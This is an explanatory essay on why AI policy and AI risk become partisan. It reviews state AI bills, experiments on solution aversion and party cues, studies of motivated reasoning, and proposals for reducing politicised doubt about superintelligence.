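How a problem is defined can affect whether legislators divide over it, as a 2019 Idaho bill shows. The bill concerned pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its first version required the software to be free of bias, and supporters told a committee that the software could let in racial bias. One opponent replied that the software didn't consider race or nationality, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers said the real unfairness was in the existing bail system.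 The bill's sponsor, a Republican, then shifted his argument to transparency, saying that people should at least be able to see how the software weighed each factor. The legislature dropped the requirement about bias but kept a public right to inspect the software's documents, and the bill passed unanimously because legislators could support it without agreeing about race.

The main example of a policy tool comes from Illinois, where a 2019 bill required employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review their video interviews. Both parties and two Chamber of Commerce witnesses supported it. In 2021 legislators considered an amendment that would have required employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state if they relied on AI alone to choose candidates for in-person interviews. The amendment had no enforcement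 provisions, and one Republican defended it as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted no.

Jacobson and colleagues connect those votes to the stronger tool. But the amendment also changed the problem from privacy to racial bias, so we can't tell from this case which change lost the votes. The division was modest, since most of the legislature still backed the measure.

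Two bills in Colorado make a better comparison because the same state considered them a year apart. The first, debated in 2021, addressed discrimination in insurance pricing that used AI by requiring insurers to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against.

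The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set up interim rules, which arguably made it the stricter of the two laws. Six academics gave evidence, all in favour. The only two witnesses opposed were from a security industry group and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition. The police chiefs' association also wanted a pause. Some of the legislators who had argued most strongly against the insurance bill voted for this one.

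Opposition to strict regulation can't explain how Republicans voted both times. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped, and their survey gives this some support, since legislators of both parties ranked academics second among the groups worth hearing on AI's ethical and social effects. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but in this case the companies that might have objected had little lobbying experience, and the technology's users disagreed. The bill also restricted government agencies rather than private businesses, which is easier for many conservatives to accept.

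The policy area may have mattered as well. Because the facial recognition bill covered schools along with the police, it looked less like another fight about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call such choices *subsystem shopping*. A policy subsystem is an established area, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own familiar problems, experts and lobbyists. Advocates of a new measure try to place it in the area with the most favorable politics. AI gives them an unusually wide choice because it could belong almost anywhere. People who want the parties to fight over a measure can use the same tactic.

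Self-interest influenced these debates, but it did not always lead people to doubt the risks. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho bill, which both parties voted for. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, and risk assessment software makes that easier. The coalition's complaint about secret software may have been sincere, and it may also have been right. But if the aim was to protect its members' income, the coalition was raising alarm about a technology for the same kind of reason that others raise doubt in what Baum calls politicised scepticism.

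### What agreement on weak laws can hide

People who agree on a mild law may still disagree about what should come next. Republicans might accept a notice requirement because it costs employers little and implies that the state approves of the technology, while Democrats might accept it because they can't pass anything stronger and hope to add to it later. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus", and it can last until somebody proposes the next step. One Illinois Democrat argued at the time that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI.

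The parties may therefore have cooperated on early AI bills largely because the bills required little. Jacobson and colleagues think cooperation has since become harder, as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding. A later bill might have failed to win votes from both parties even if no legislator had changed their mind about AI.

Four cases are too few to separate four triggers, especially when several changed at once. All four cases ended in laws, so the method misses any bill that a party fight killed. A researcher who already knows how a vote ended can nearly always find something in the debate to explain it. Using the triggers to predict votes on bills that legislators had not yet debated would be more convincing. The survey also has no responses from legislators in California or Texas, the two most populous states.

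A simpler explanation would be that party division depends on which organised groups get involved. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, followed party divisions in Congress on 18 issues from 1975 to 2004 and concluded that when the public isn't paying attention, parties have few reasons to fight unless groups with competing interests mobilise around an issue. That fits three of the state bills well. Nobody seriously opposed Illinois's first bill, organised groups both supported and opposed Colorado's insurance bill, and opposition to Colorado's facial recognition bill was weak.

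Idaho fits less well, because defence lawyers and the bail industry were in conflict there and the legislature was still unanimous. Republicans may have trusted an established business lobby, or the change of argument may have worked as Jacobson and colleagues say, but one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When people dislike the remedy

In Colorado, the two sides disagreed about how much racial bias there was in insurance and about what the state should do. The second disagreement could have contributed to the first through *solution aversion*, in which people deny or play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.

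*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies that tested whether people deny a problem when they dislike its solution. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes one in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the twenty-first century. Some participants then evaluated a regulatory remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others evaluated a free-market remedy, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulatory remedy believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market remedy. Democrats believed the statement equally often in both conditions.

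Everyone saw the same climate evidence, and a carbon tax has no bearing on how much the planet will warm. But the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the 33-point difference probably depends on a few dozen Republicans in each condition. Its direction is more believable than its exact size. We also can't tell from comparing two remedies whether regulation made Republicans more doubtful or the market remedy made them less so.

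The result may also have explanations other than self-deception. A Republican might take the mention of a carbon tax as a sign that political opponents wrote the statement, and trust its figures less. People's beliefs about AI companies similarly affect how they interpret those companies' warnings. Another participant might privately accept the forecast but deny it to protest the tax. Both would give the same survey answers as someone who had fooled themselves, but a more neutral source might persuade the first, while the second never doubted the science.

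Liberals reacted in the same way when Campbell and Kay changed the subject to violent home break-ins. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. The popular remedies for climate change happen to offend conservatives. If the usual remedy for a problem offended liberals, we should expect more of the doubters to be liberals.

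*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), a later paper by the same team, reports four experiments on issues that concerned liberals and conservatives equally. When the researchers attached remedies that appealed to one side or the other, the two sides disagreed about how important the issues were. People who disliked the remedy played the problem down, and people who liked it exaggerated the problem, an effect Kafka and colleagues call *solution attraction*. One experiment also suggested that zero-sum beliefs, the idea that any gain for one party must be a loss for the other, play a role.

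Solution attraction may influence people who worry about AI. Someone who already wanted to rein in large technology companies has a reason to find AI frightening, just as someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to find it harmless. A gap between the parties can therefore open because either side, or both, changed its view, and a poll taken afterwards can't show which. To find out, pollsters would have to ask about the problem before anyone proposed a remedy.

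Solution aversion is not automatic, though. In the survey of state legislators, 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but only 38% wanted formal regulation. At least some of them must have taken the problem seriously while disliking the remedy. Perhaps that was easy in 2021, when few people connected AI with any particular law. If so, the same legislators might become more doubtful about the risks once they faced a specific bill they disliked. Legislators may also be better than other people at judging a problem separately from its remedy, because they deal with unwelcome remedies every week.

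The experiments suggest that people can examine a doubt, including their own, by changing the proposed remedy and seeing whether the doubt shrinks. Someone who rejects a forecast of AI disaster when the remedy is a new federal agency could ask whether it would seem more plausible if the remedy were prizes for private safety research. Someone who finds the forecast convincing can try the same exercise with a remedy they would hate.

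### Following the party

Voters can learn which side their party is on even if they have never thought about the policy in question. When President Nixon imposed wage and price controls in 1971, an unusual step for a Republican, ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their view of such controls. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, borrow this example from the political scientist John Zaller. The change looks like the effect of a party cue, but Nixon also gave reasons for his policy, and those may have persuaded some people. An experiment can isolate the cue's effect by giving people the cue without any argument.

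Macy and colleagues did this online with 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, in two versions of the same experiment. They wrote 20 statements about unfamiliar questions that might one day become controversial, on subjects such as robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had tested the statements in advance to find ones on which the parties differed little. They then randomly divided the participants into ten groups, called "worlds", without telling them that other worlds existed.

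In two of the worlds, participants gave their opinions without any information about what others thought. In the other eight, they could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats had, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were level. Each new answer updated this information for the next participant in that world.

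A small early difference could therefore reinforce itself. If three of the first five Democrats agreed with a statement but only two of the first five Republicans did, the statement would turn blue. Later Democrats would then be a little more likely to agree with it and later Republicans a little less, which would tend to keep it blue.

In the first version, a survey of 2,271 people, the cue had a fairly small effect on each answer. With the cue, 62% of answers matched the earlier majority in the participant's own party, compared with 51% without it. But many small effects in the same direction added up to a substantial divide between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with their party, the average partisan gap on a statement was about 10 points in the worlds without cues and 29 points in the worlds with them. Among the rest, the gap was about 8 points without cues and 21 with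 them.

The parties also took different sides in different worlds. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans disagreed, but in four others the majorities were reversed. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in some worlds and less favourable in others. When Macy and colleagues compared the cue worlds in pairs, the party more favourable to a statement differed 49% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

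The difference between the parties among the first ten people to answer was a good predictor of the difference among everyone who followed, with a correlation of 0.67 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The statement's own appeal to each party, measured in the worlds without cues, was a weaker predictor. The paper gives its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

In the second version, 2,310 people had a chance to win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before each prediction, they chose the best of three explanations for their party's position, and afterward they gave their own opinion. Macy and colleagues expected the prize to make people pay more attention to the cue, but 38% of the predictions in the cue worlds went against the cue. This time a statement's own appeal predicted the final sides better (a correlation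 of 0.69) than the first ten people's opinions did (0.42).

Macy and colleagues suspect that asking people for an explanation drew their attention to the statement itself. If they are right, party cues influence people less when they have just considered why their party might hold a position. The two versions differed in several ways, so we can't be sure that the explanation task was responsible. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that voters will adopt whatever position their party has taken. They seem to follow their party less when they think about the substance, which most people rarely have time to do for a new technology.

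The design also gave early participants more influence. Participants learned which party was ahead but not by how much, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of 50. Macy and colleagues withheld the size of the lead because the influence of the first participants had faded over time in another team's earlier experiment on musical tastes. They argue that this is realistic, since people usually know which party backs a policy without knowing the percentages. That seems fair for well-known disputes, but most people may have heard nothing from either party on a new issue. The experiment also asked participants for each opinion "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican", which people seldom do in ordinary conversation.

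In other respects the cues were weak. They came from anonymous strangers, with no party leaders, television hosts or friends to reinforce them, so real cues could be much stronger. Real cues also come with arguments, which opponents attack.

### Chance or old divisions?

If a few strangers can determine which party supports robot lawyers, other party divisions may be accidents too. Republicans might have been more worried about AI, and Democrats more doubtful of its risks, if a few influential people had spoken first on the other side. According to *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, such accidents can grow because similar people tend to associate with one another, which amplifies chance correlations.

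Many political scientists would expect luck to matter less. They would expect a new issue to join an existing division, with the parties' older commitments largely determining their sides. We can call this the *absorption view*. The political scientist Kyle Saunders takes this view of AI among ordinary voters in *AIPolitics 19*, predicting that it will divide them by party, as trade and immigration did. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) provide some support from other issues in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, concluding that the Republicans and Democrats who have polarised did so across whole policy domains rather than one issue at a time. Someone with a consistent outlook on the size of government could then work out a position on AI regulation without waiting for a cue from their party.

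The experiment contains a small test of this idea. Opinions that went together in one world mostly did not go together in the others, although they should have if each party had a deep outlook that tied its opinions together. In two of the worlds, for example, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years, but in a third they were more likely to think so. Macy and colleagues calculated how strongly every pair of statements went together in each world. On average, the pattern in one world explained only 3% of the variation in another.

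But they had picked statements with as little connection to party as they could find. That was the right way to test whether chance can decide the sides, and the experiment showed that it can. It doesn't show how often this happens in real politics, where a new issue usually arrives with connections to old ones. The second version of the experiment gives some idea of the difference, because chance mattered less when people paid more attention to what a statement meant. Real early movers are also senators, donors and company executives rather than a random sample of party members. They have their own commitments and interests, and would probably take similar positions if history ran again.

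The state bills suggest that new issues are absorbed into existing party disagreements, at least when they clearly fit one. The Colorado insurance debate became an argument about civil rights and business regulation, and legislators split predictably, voting as they usually do on those subjects. The survey results suggest the same, with large gaps between the parties on police and military AI and almost none on self-driving cars.

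Which old quarrel a bill would join was much harder to predict than which sides the parties would take afterwards. Idaho's bill could have been about race, bail or secret software, and its sponsor switched from one to another in the middle of the debate. Other legislators might have chosen differently, or a stubborn sponsor might have lost the vote. Luck and personal judgement therefore probably matter more in determining the quarrel than the sides.

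Absorption can also be temporary. Jochim's main example is education. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 to abolish the federal Department of Education, and Republicans in Congress fought to reduce the federal role in schools in the mid-1990s. Although the issue fitted the parties' basic disagreement about government, large majorities of both parties voted in 2001 for the No Child Left Behind Act, which greatly expanded the federal role in schools. Immigration moved in the opposite direction, from a compromise reform in 1986 to deep party division.

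Jochim attributes such reversals to public attention. When voters care about an issue and think badly of a party's record on it, that party risks losing elections if it keeps fighting, so it compromises. Republicans were in that position on education in the 1990s. Her evidence comes from votes in Congress and ends in 2004, so it provides little information about what voters believed and may not apply to today's more divided parties. But it does show that parties can compromise for a time on an issue that closely matches an old division between them.

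AI may also be hard to absorb because, Saunders argues, it cuts across party lines among donors, officials and policy specialists. He gives the example of Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, and Bernie Sanders, who are on the same side of the main party divide but far apart on AI. He also sees hostility to AI in parts of both the labour left and the populist right. If leaders of the same party disagree, voters receive conflicting cues, which makes it harder to establish the kind of self-reinforcing lead seen in the experiment.

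The absorption view is easy to defend after the event, since almost any outcome will resemble some older division. If Republicans became the doubters, people could point to their dislike of regulation, and if Democrats did, to their trust in scientific institutions or their ties to parts of the technology industry. The view therefore needs predictions made in advance. Saunders quotes one from the economist Arnold Kling, who predicts that by 2028 anyone who speaks up for AI at the Democratic convention will be booed out of the hall. Saunders has also said what would count against his own claim that AI could split the existing coalitions. If AI clearly raises unemployment, or the revolt against data centres keeps spreading, and voters still haven't divided over AI within an election cycle or two, he will accept that the split was only a quarrel among donors.

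## Why do people keep a position that marks their side, and what loosens it?

Voters who take their party's view of a new technology often keep it even when better evidence arrives. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people judge risks, argues that this is because, for most people, sharing their friends' opinion matters more than having the right one.

### What does a mistaken opinion cost?

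Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, argue that the planet will warm by about the same amount whatever one person buys or votes for, so a mistaken opinion about the climate does that person almost no harm. But it can damage their relationships with the people around them. Co-workers may shun a refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to worrying about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax runs the same risk. Both depend on their colleagues for company and practical help, so each is better off believing what those colleagues believe.

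On this account, people don't have to work this out consciously. They notice and credit information that supports their group's view and find reasons to dismiss the rest. This is *identity-protective reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion fits the beliefs of one's group. People who are good at handling evidence should be especially good at it. One person's error does almost no harm, but when everyone reasons this way, the public can misjudge a serious risk and suffer badly for it. Kahan and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding a cow to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it.

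A voter who considers only their own gain has little incentive to be right about climate policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the right policy is worth $10,000 to a voter who has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter, less than almost any friendship. But if the policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, and the voter cares about all of them equally, being right is worth $300,000.

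The argument applies best to people who mostly look after themselves, or who don't think of their opinions as having consequences. That probably describes most of us most of the time. It applies less well to someone who has made a career of preventing a catastrophe, although that person's colleagues are also likely to care a lot about what he or she thinks of the danger.

People can also keep their friends by saying what their side expects without believing it, as the senator in Whitehouse's story did. Kahan and colleagues think most people come to believe it, because holding an opinion that clashes with their values is uncomfortable even in private.

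### Which subjects divide people who know more?

Kahan and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability to understand and use numbers (numeracy). People with higher scores rated the risk very slightly lower, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy. If doubt came from ignorance, they should have rated it higher.

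Values mattered far more. People who accept social rank and dislike collective interference with individuals, whom the researchers call hierarchical individualists, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. Egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4. Concern rose with science and numeracy scores among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was widest among people with the highest scores. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked about nuclear power.

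The widening was small, though. Each of those two correlations accounts for only about 1% of the differences in concern within its group, while the groups were more than four points apart. The average member of each group was an independent who leaned slightly to one side, so the groups weren't parties. Kahan and colleagues presented their argument about social costs as a provisional explanation that still needed to be tested in experiments, since a single survey can't show what produced the pattern.

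Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, checked whether the pattern holds on other subjects. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans, and looked at whether conservatives and liberals were further apart among people with more general education, more science education or higher scores on a science quiz:

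| Topic | People in the analysis | Political divide | Wider with general education | Wider with science education | Wider with quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | 141 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No | No | No | No |
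| Genetically modified foods | 835 | No | No | No | No |

Here "yes" means a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Most of the effects were modest. On stem cells, the greater division among people with higher quiz scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in opinion that other factors didn't explain. On climate change the figure was nearly 10%, but it comes from only 141 people and could be far off.

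Among controversial technologies, more education went with wider political gaps only where politics already divided people. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found a similarly uneven pattern. Better-educated people disagreed more about the facts of climate change, but not more about those of immigration. Education alone doesn't produce a wide gap among the best informed, so such a gap is a useful sign that an issue has become political.

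It is weaker evidence about the cause. Drummond and Fischhoff note that people who merely think they know a lot of science also tend to be more polarized, which casts some doubt on the idea that actual skill is the cause. Perhaps education makes people surer of opinions they would have held anyway, or exposes them to more party cues.

### Are skilled reasoners more partisan?

Experiments can test more directly whether people use their reasoning skill to protect their side. The best-known one gives people a table of invented results and asks what it shows. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains the puzzle with these figures:

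| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. But someone who compares only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, would conclude the opposite. Working out the percentages takes some effort, and people may make that effort only when they dislike the easy answer.

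Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that numerate people were much better than others at interpreting figures presented as results from a skin-treatment trial. When the same figures were presented as data on gun control, answers divided along political lines, most sharply among the most numerate. On gun control, their skill helped them only when the right answer suited their politics.

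Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Persson and colleagues tried in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), registering their plan before they collected data. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a later paper with three of the same authors, says the attempt failed to find the pattern. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class the attempt's results as mixed. They list one independent team that reproduced the original finding, six that failed and three with mixed results.

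The original researchers had replied that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study, from a nationally representative panel that one of those researchers agreed was good enough. Each person got one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

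More numerate people answered more accurately, and their advantage was about the same whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original subject, political bias was if anything larger among the less numerate. They were 19 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate, though this gap between the groups could be due to chance. The results are strong evidence against the claim that clever people are the most partisan reasoners, at least on this task.

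Across the five subjects, people were still 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the result favoured their side. People do seem to read evidence in their group's favour, as Kahan argued, but the effect is modest and skill doesn't make it worse. The bias may also shrink when the evidence is easier to read. In *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference study by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), it dropped significantly when participants saw a simplified version of the problem. This is less encouraging for AI risk, where much of the evidence can't be reduced to a simple table.

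Few people in these experiments became more extreme after reading evidence. In *Contested science*, about 12% of participants came to hold their original view on climate change more strongly, and about 9% did on nanotechnology. The people whose views on climate change hardened came from across the range of opinion. Nearly all of those whose views on nanotechnology hardened had started out convinced of its benefits.

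### Could they just trust different sources?

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of the evidence for biased reasoning about climate change also fits people who want the truth but disagree about whom to believe. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican read the same report by university scientists. The Democrat trusts such scientists and becomes more worried, while the Republican thinks they lean left and is hardly moved, though neither is protecting a group. If well-educated people know more about who wrote each report, they will distinguish more thoroughly between sources they trust and sources they don't, which would produce the widening gaps in the surveys.

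Drummond and Fischhoff's results give this some support. On all six topics, people who trusted the scientific community more were more likely to accept its findings. They found no reliable sign that the relationship depended on politics or education.

*Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants read arguments about drilling for oil. Republicans thought an argument was weak when it was labelled Democratic and better when the same argument was labelled Republican, and Democrats also favoured arguments from their own side. Loyalty and trust are hard to separate as explanations for this. Few readers can check claims about oil for themselves, so trust could explain the result just as well as loyalty.

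The numerical puzzle helps because participants only have to work out what the table shows, so they don't have to trust anybody. Even so, an honest reader might check a surprising table more carefully than an expected one. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had raised the related objection that skilled reasoners might be relying on their existing beliefs about a subject and not on their political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues measured and controlled for those beliefs, and the political effect fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Differences in which sources people trust can't easily explain the remaining effect, though they could explain much of the disagreement outside the laboratory, where people rarely see the raw figures.

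Researchers could test this better by asking people how far they trust a source before revealing its conclusion. Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 70% chance that a new AI system is safe, and expects a laboratory's safety test to be right 80% of the time, whether or not the system is safe. If the result is "dangerous", then by Bayes' rule the doubter should lower the chance of safety to 37%. The doubter's confidence in this result should also fall, from 80% to 63%, because a surprising result is more likely to be wrong.

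Thinking less of a source after it disagrees with you is therefore not proof of bias. But a doubter who still puts the chance of safety at 65% has discounted the test much more than his or her own figures allow. If people regularly did this with conclusions their group dislikes, but not with equally surprising conclusions unrelated to their group, that would be evidence of identity-protective reasoning. If they revised their views as their earlier figures implied in both cases, differences in trust would be the better explanation. The same standard should apply to worriers who receive a reassuring verdict.

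Trust could itself come from group loyalty, in which case both explanations would be partly right. The difference still matters when trying to change minds, because someone who distrusts the source may listen to a different one, while someone who fears losing friends needs to be able to change their mind without losing them.

### Telling people what the experts think

One popular way to counter climate doubt is to tell people that more than 97% of climate scientists agree that climate change is happening. This assumes that doubters don't know about the agreement and would defer to the scientists if they did.

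Bayes and colleagues review mixed results. In one study, Republicans and independents who didn't believe in climate change said they felt manipulated and pressured by a message about the scientific consensus. Another found that 72% of strong Republicans already knew that scientists think humans are causing climate change, but only 36% thought so themselves. At least half of those who knew were therefore unconvinced. The message might do more for people who have never heard it.

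There is no such agreement to announce on superintelligence. Anyone writing an honest message would have to say that experts disagree, and readers would have to decide which experts to believe. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* gives some idea of how they decide. In that experiment, people believed a scientific claim less when the person disputing it had relevant expertise, and also when that person had nothing to gain. The effects were fairly small, at 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively, and appeared only among people who knew more science.

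Discounting people with something to gain is sensible, but in the AI dispute it would rule out many of the experts. An executive who dismisses the danger may want to avoid regulation, and a researcher who warns of it may depend on donors who fear it.

Baum recommends redoubling efforts to build a scientific consensus on superintelligence and then publicising it. He accepts that this will be difficult and that, as with climate change, a consensus wouldn't end politicised scepticism. Expert agreement is also much weaker evidence for the public if the experts agreed partly because a united front would be persuasive, rather than because they studied the question and independently reached the same view.

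Narrower agreements are more promising. The sceptics and worriers in the 2023 forecasting project both thought that AI would very probably outperform people at most kinds of thinking by 2100. If a larger, more representative group of experts agreed, that would be worth telling people who doubt AI will become so capable, although it wouldn't settle how dangerous AI would be.

### Warning people in advance

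Another approach, often called inoculation by analogy with vaccines, is to warn people about misleading techniques before they meet them. A lesson might show how a company can make a settled question look open by hiring a few credentialed doubters. The hope is that people will recognise the technique later.

The method has an advantage in disputes without a consensus, because people can learn to spot a bad argument without knowing which conclusion is true. Useful warnings about bad arguments over AI would have to cover both sides. Readers could learn to be wary when someone demands proof that nobody could supply, or jumps from "we can't rule it out" to "it will almost certainly happen". They could also learn to ask who paid for a report.

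Such warnings can easily go wrong. Suppose that after a lesson, people rate both misleading and sound articles 20 points less believable. They have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. A fair trial therefore has to include good arguments as well as bad ones, and should include arguments for alarm as well as for doubt. If one side writes the lessons, it will be tempted to use its opponents' honest arguments as examples of misleading ones.

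Drawing on similar research, Baum advises people correcting misinformation to concentrate on the correct information, warn readers before repeating a false claim, and always supply the truth to replace it. This works for checkable facts, such as what an AI company told a legislature or what a test found, but not for forecasts about superintelligence, because nobody has the correct information to supply. Calling either a low or a high estimate of the risk "misinformation" would assume the answer.

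Baum also warns against assuming that facts alone will correct mistaken beliefs, and Kahan and colleagues agree, but that warning now looks a little too strong. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people who were better with numbers read unwelcome evidence more accurately, so clear figures and the skill to read them should help somewhat.

### Hearing it from one's own side

Kahan and colleagues recommend using messengers from many communities, so that accepting a finding doesn't feel like joining the other side. This could help whether people are protecting their identity or trust different sources. It also doesn't require experts to agree, since a Republican who worries about AI can be credible to other Republicans even if half of all computer scientists think the worry is foolish.

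*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone from your own party disagrees with you. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

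People who talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them felt less partisan afterwards than people whose own-party chatbot agreed. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points at the start, shrank by about 3 points. It shrank by about 5 points when the chatbot came from the other party and agreed with them. But participants' positions on the issue didn't detectably change in either group, and the differences in warmth had gone a month later.

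But a month later, people who had talked to a chatbot that shared their party and disagreed with them still thought the party's supporters were further from their own position. So hearing dissent from their own side may loosen people's attachment to the party before it changes their minds about the issue. If Kahan is right about the social penalties for dissent, this weaker attachment could make a later change of mind easier, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

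The test made persuasion hard, because the chats lasted at most four exchanges, participants had picked an issue they cared about, and a chatbot told to act like a Republican is no substitute for a trusted friend or senator. Opinions about AI risk might be easier to influence, since few voters hold firm ones. Among people who do, the right messenger may matter a lot. The worriers in the 2023 project expected to lower their estimates sharply if certain safety researchers did the same, though people can be wrong about what would persuade them.

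Own-side messengers may also be hard to find, because their side can punish them for dissenting. Bayes and colleagues cite a study in which Republican voters rated officials as less competent to handle the next natural disaster if those officials had linked disasters to climate change. Messengers can also spread a mistake as easily as a correction. A respected Democrat could reassure Democrats about AI, and a respected Republican could alarm Republicans, even if what they said was wrong.

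Changing the proposed remedy may do more than changing the messenger. Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment accepted a forecast of warming far more readily when it came with a market remedy. Kahan and colleagues similarly recommend describing policies in ways that appeal to people with different values. This approach doesn't need a consensus either. But accepting that a danger is real because you like the remedy is no better reasoning than rejecting it because you don't, so the approach removes one source of bias only if the remedies offered are balanced.

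### Learning from experience

Bayes and colleagues reviewed research on whether extreme weather makes people less partisan about climate change, and found little sign that it does. This is surprising because people in the path of a hurricane can be harmed by believing that hurricanes are no threat, which reverses Kahan's calculation.

People do notice unusual weather. After 18 major hurricanes, discussion of climate change on Twitter rose by 80% in the affected regions, but the increase faded quickly. A study of 46 countries found that unusual temperatures slightly increased internet searches about climate change for a few days. In China, people searched after hot weather for ways to cope with it rather than ways to limit climate change.

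People also disagree about what caused the weather. In Pittsburgh, Democrats were more likely than others to blame climate change for flood risks, even when both had noticed the same change in those risks. After a hurricane in North Carolina, Republicans who were directly affected moved closer to Democrats on average, but the most engaged and strongly partisan Republicans became more doubtful. Party also affected how people responded to danger. During a 2017 hurricane in Florida, people in Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow evacuation advice than people in Democratic-leaning ones, a gap that hadn't existed in earlier storms.

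That last finding is a problem for the simplest version of Kahan's argument, in which people drop their group's view when a mistake could seriously harm them. Ignoring an evacuation order can be fatal, so by that argument the partisan gap should have closed. The gap is easier to explain if many Republicans had come to distrust the people giving the advice. They may also have had practical reasons to stay that happened to correlate with party.

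People who believed that extreme weather was harming them were more supportive of measures to adapt to it, whether or not they had experienced such weather. It may be easier to believe in a harm and want protection from it than to accept a disputed explanation of its cause.

AI accidents could work in the same way. Someone who has lost money to an AI-assisted fraud, or whose company has been hacked by AI agents, might support better security while still thinking that superintelligence is a fantasy. Those views would be consistent, because small harms are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. People couldn't learn about that risk by experiencing extinction, because nobody would survive, and years without a disaster can't settle whether the risk is real either.

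### Reducing the supply of insincere doubt

Most of these methods try to change the people who hear a claim, but Baum's other proposals concern the people who make it. He wants researchers who discuss superintelligence to know how others might use their doubts. For example, an honest sceptic might decline to speak at an event whose organisers want to use the talk to oppose regulation. He also asks everyone in the debate to do their analysis before drawing conclusions.

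The request to analyse first is hard to object to, and it applies to people who warn of disaster as much as to those who doubt it. But if careful sceptics follow the advice about speaking invitations and stay away from political events, less careful people will take their places, and the public will hear a worse version of the case for doubt. A sceptic could instead accept the invitation and say plainly which policies their doubts do and don't count against.

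Baum also suggests persuading AI companies, before they settle on a strategy, not to politicise doubt. In 2018 this would have taken little effort to try. Companies would have to give up a tactic that may be profitable, so persuasion would probably work best when they expect the tactic to damage their reputation or when regulation would cost them little. Even if it worked, voters would still side with their friends and distrust some sources, so a sincere partisan divide could grow without industry's help.

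His last proposal is that governments should base policy on a balanced reading of current knowledge and not let anyone exploit the burden of proof for private gain. He adds that the world cannot afford to wait for proof that superintelligence would be catastrophic. His proposal would let a government act while the public remains divided, but a doubter can fairly ask who decides what counts as balanced. If one party appoints everyone who makes that decision, the other party's supporters will have a new reason to distrust it.

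## How did doubt about climate change become partisan?

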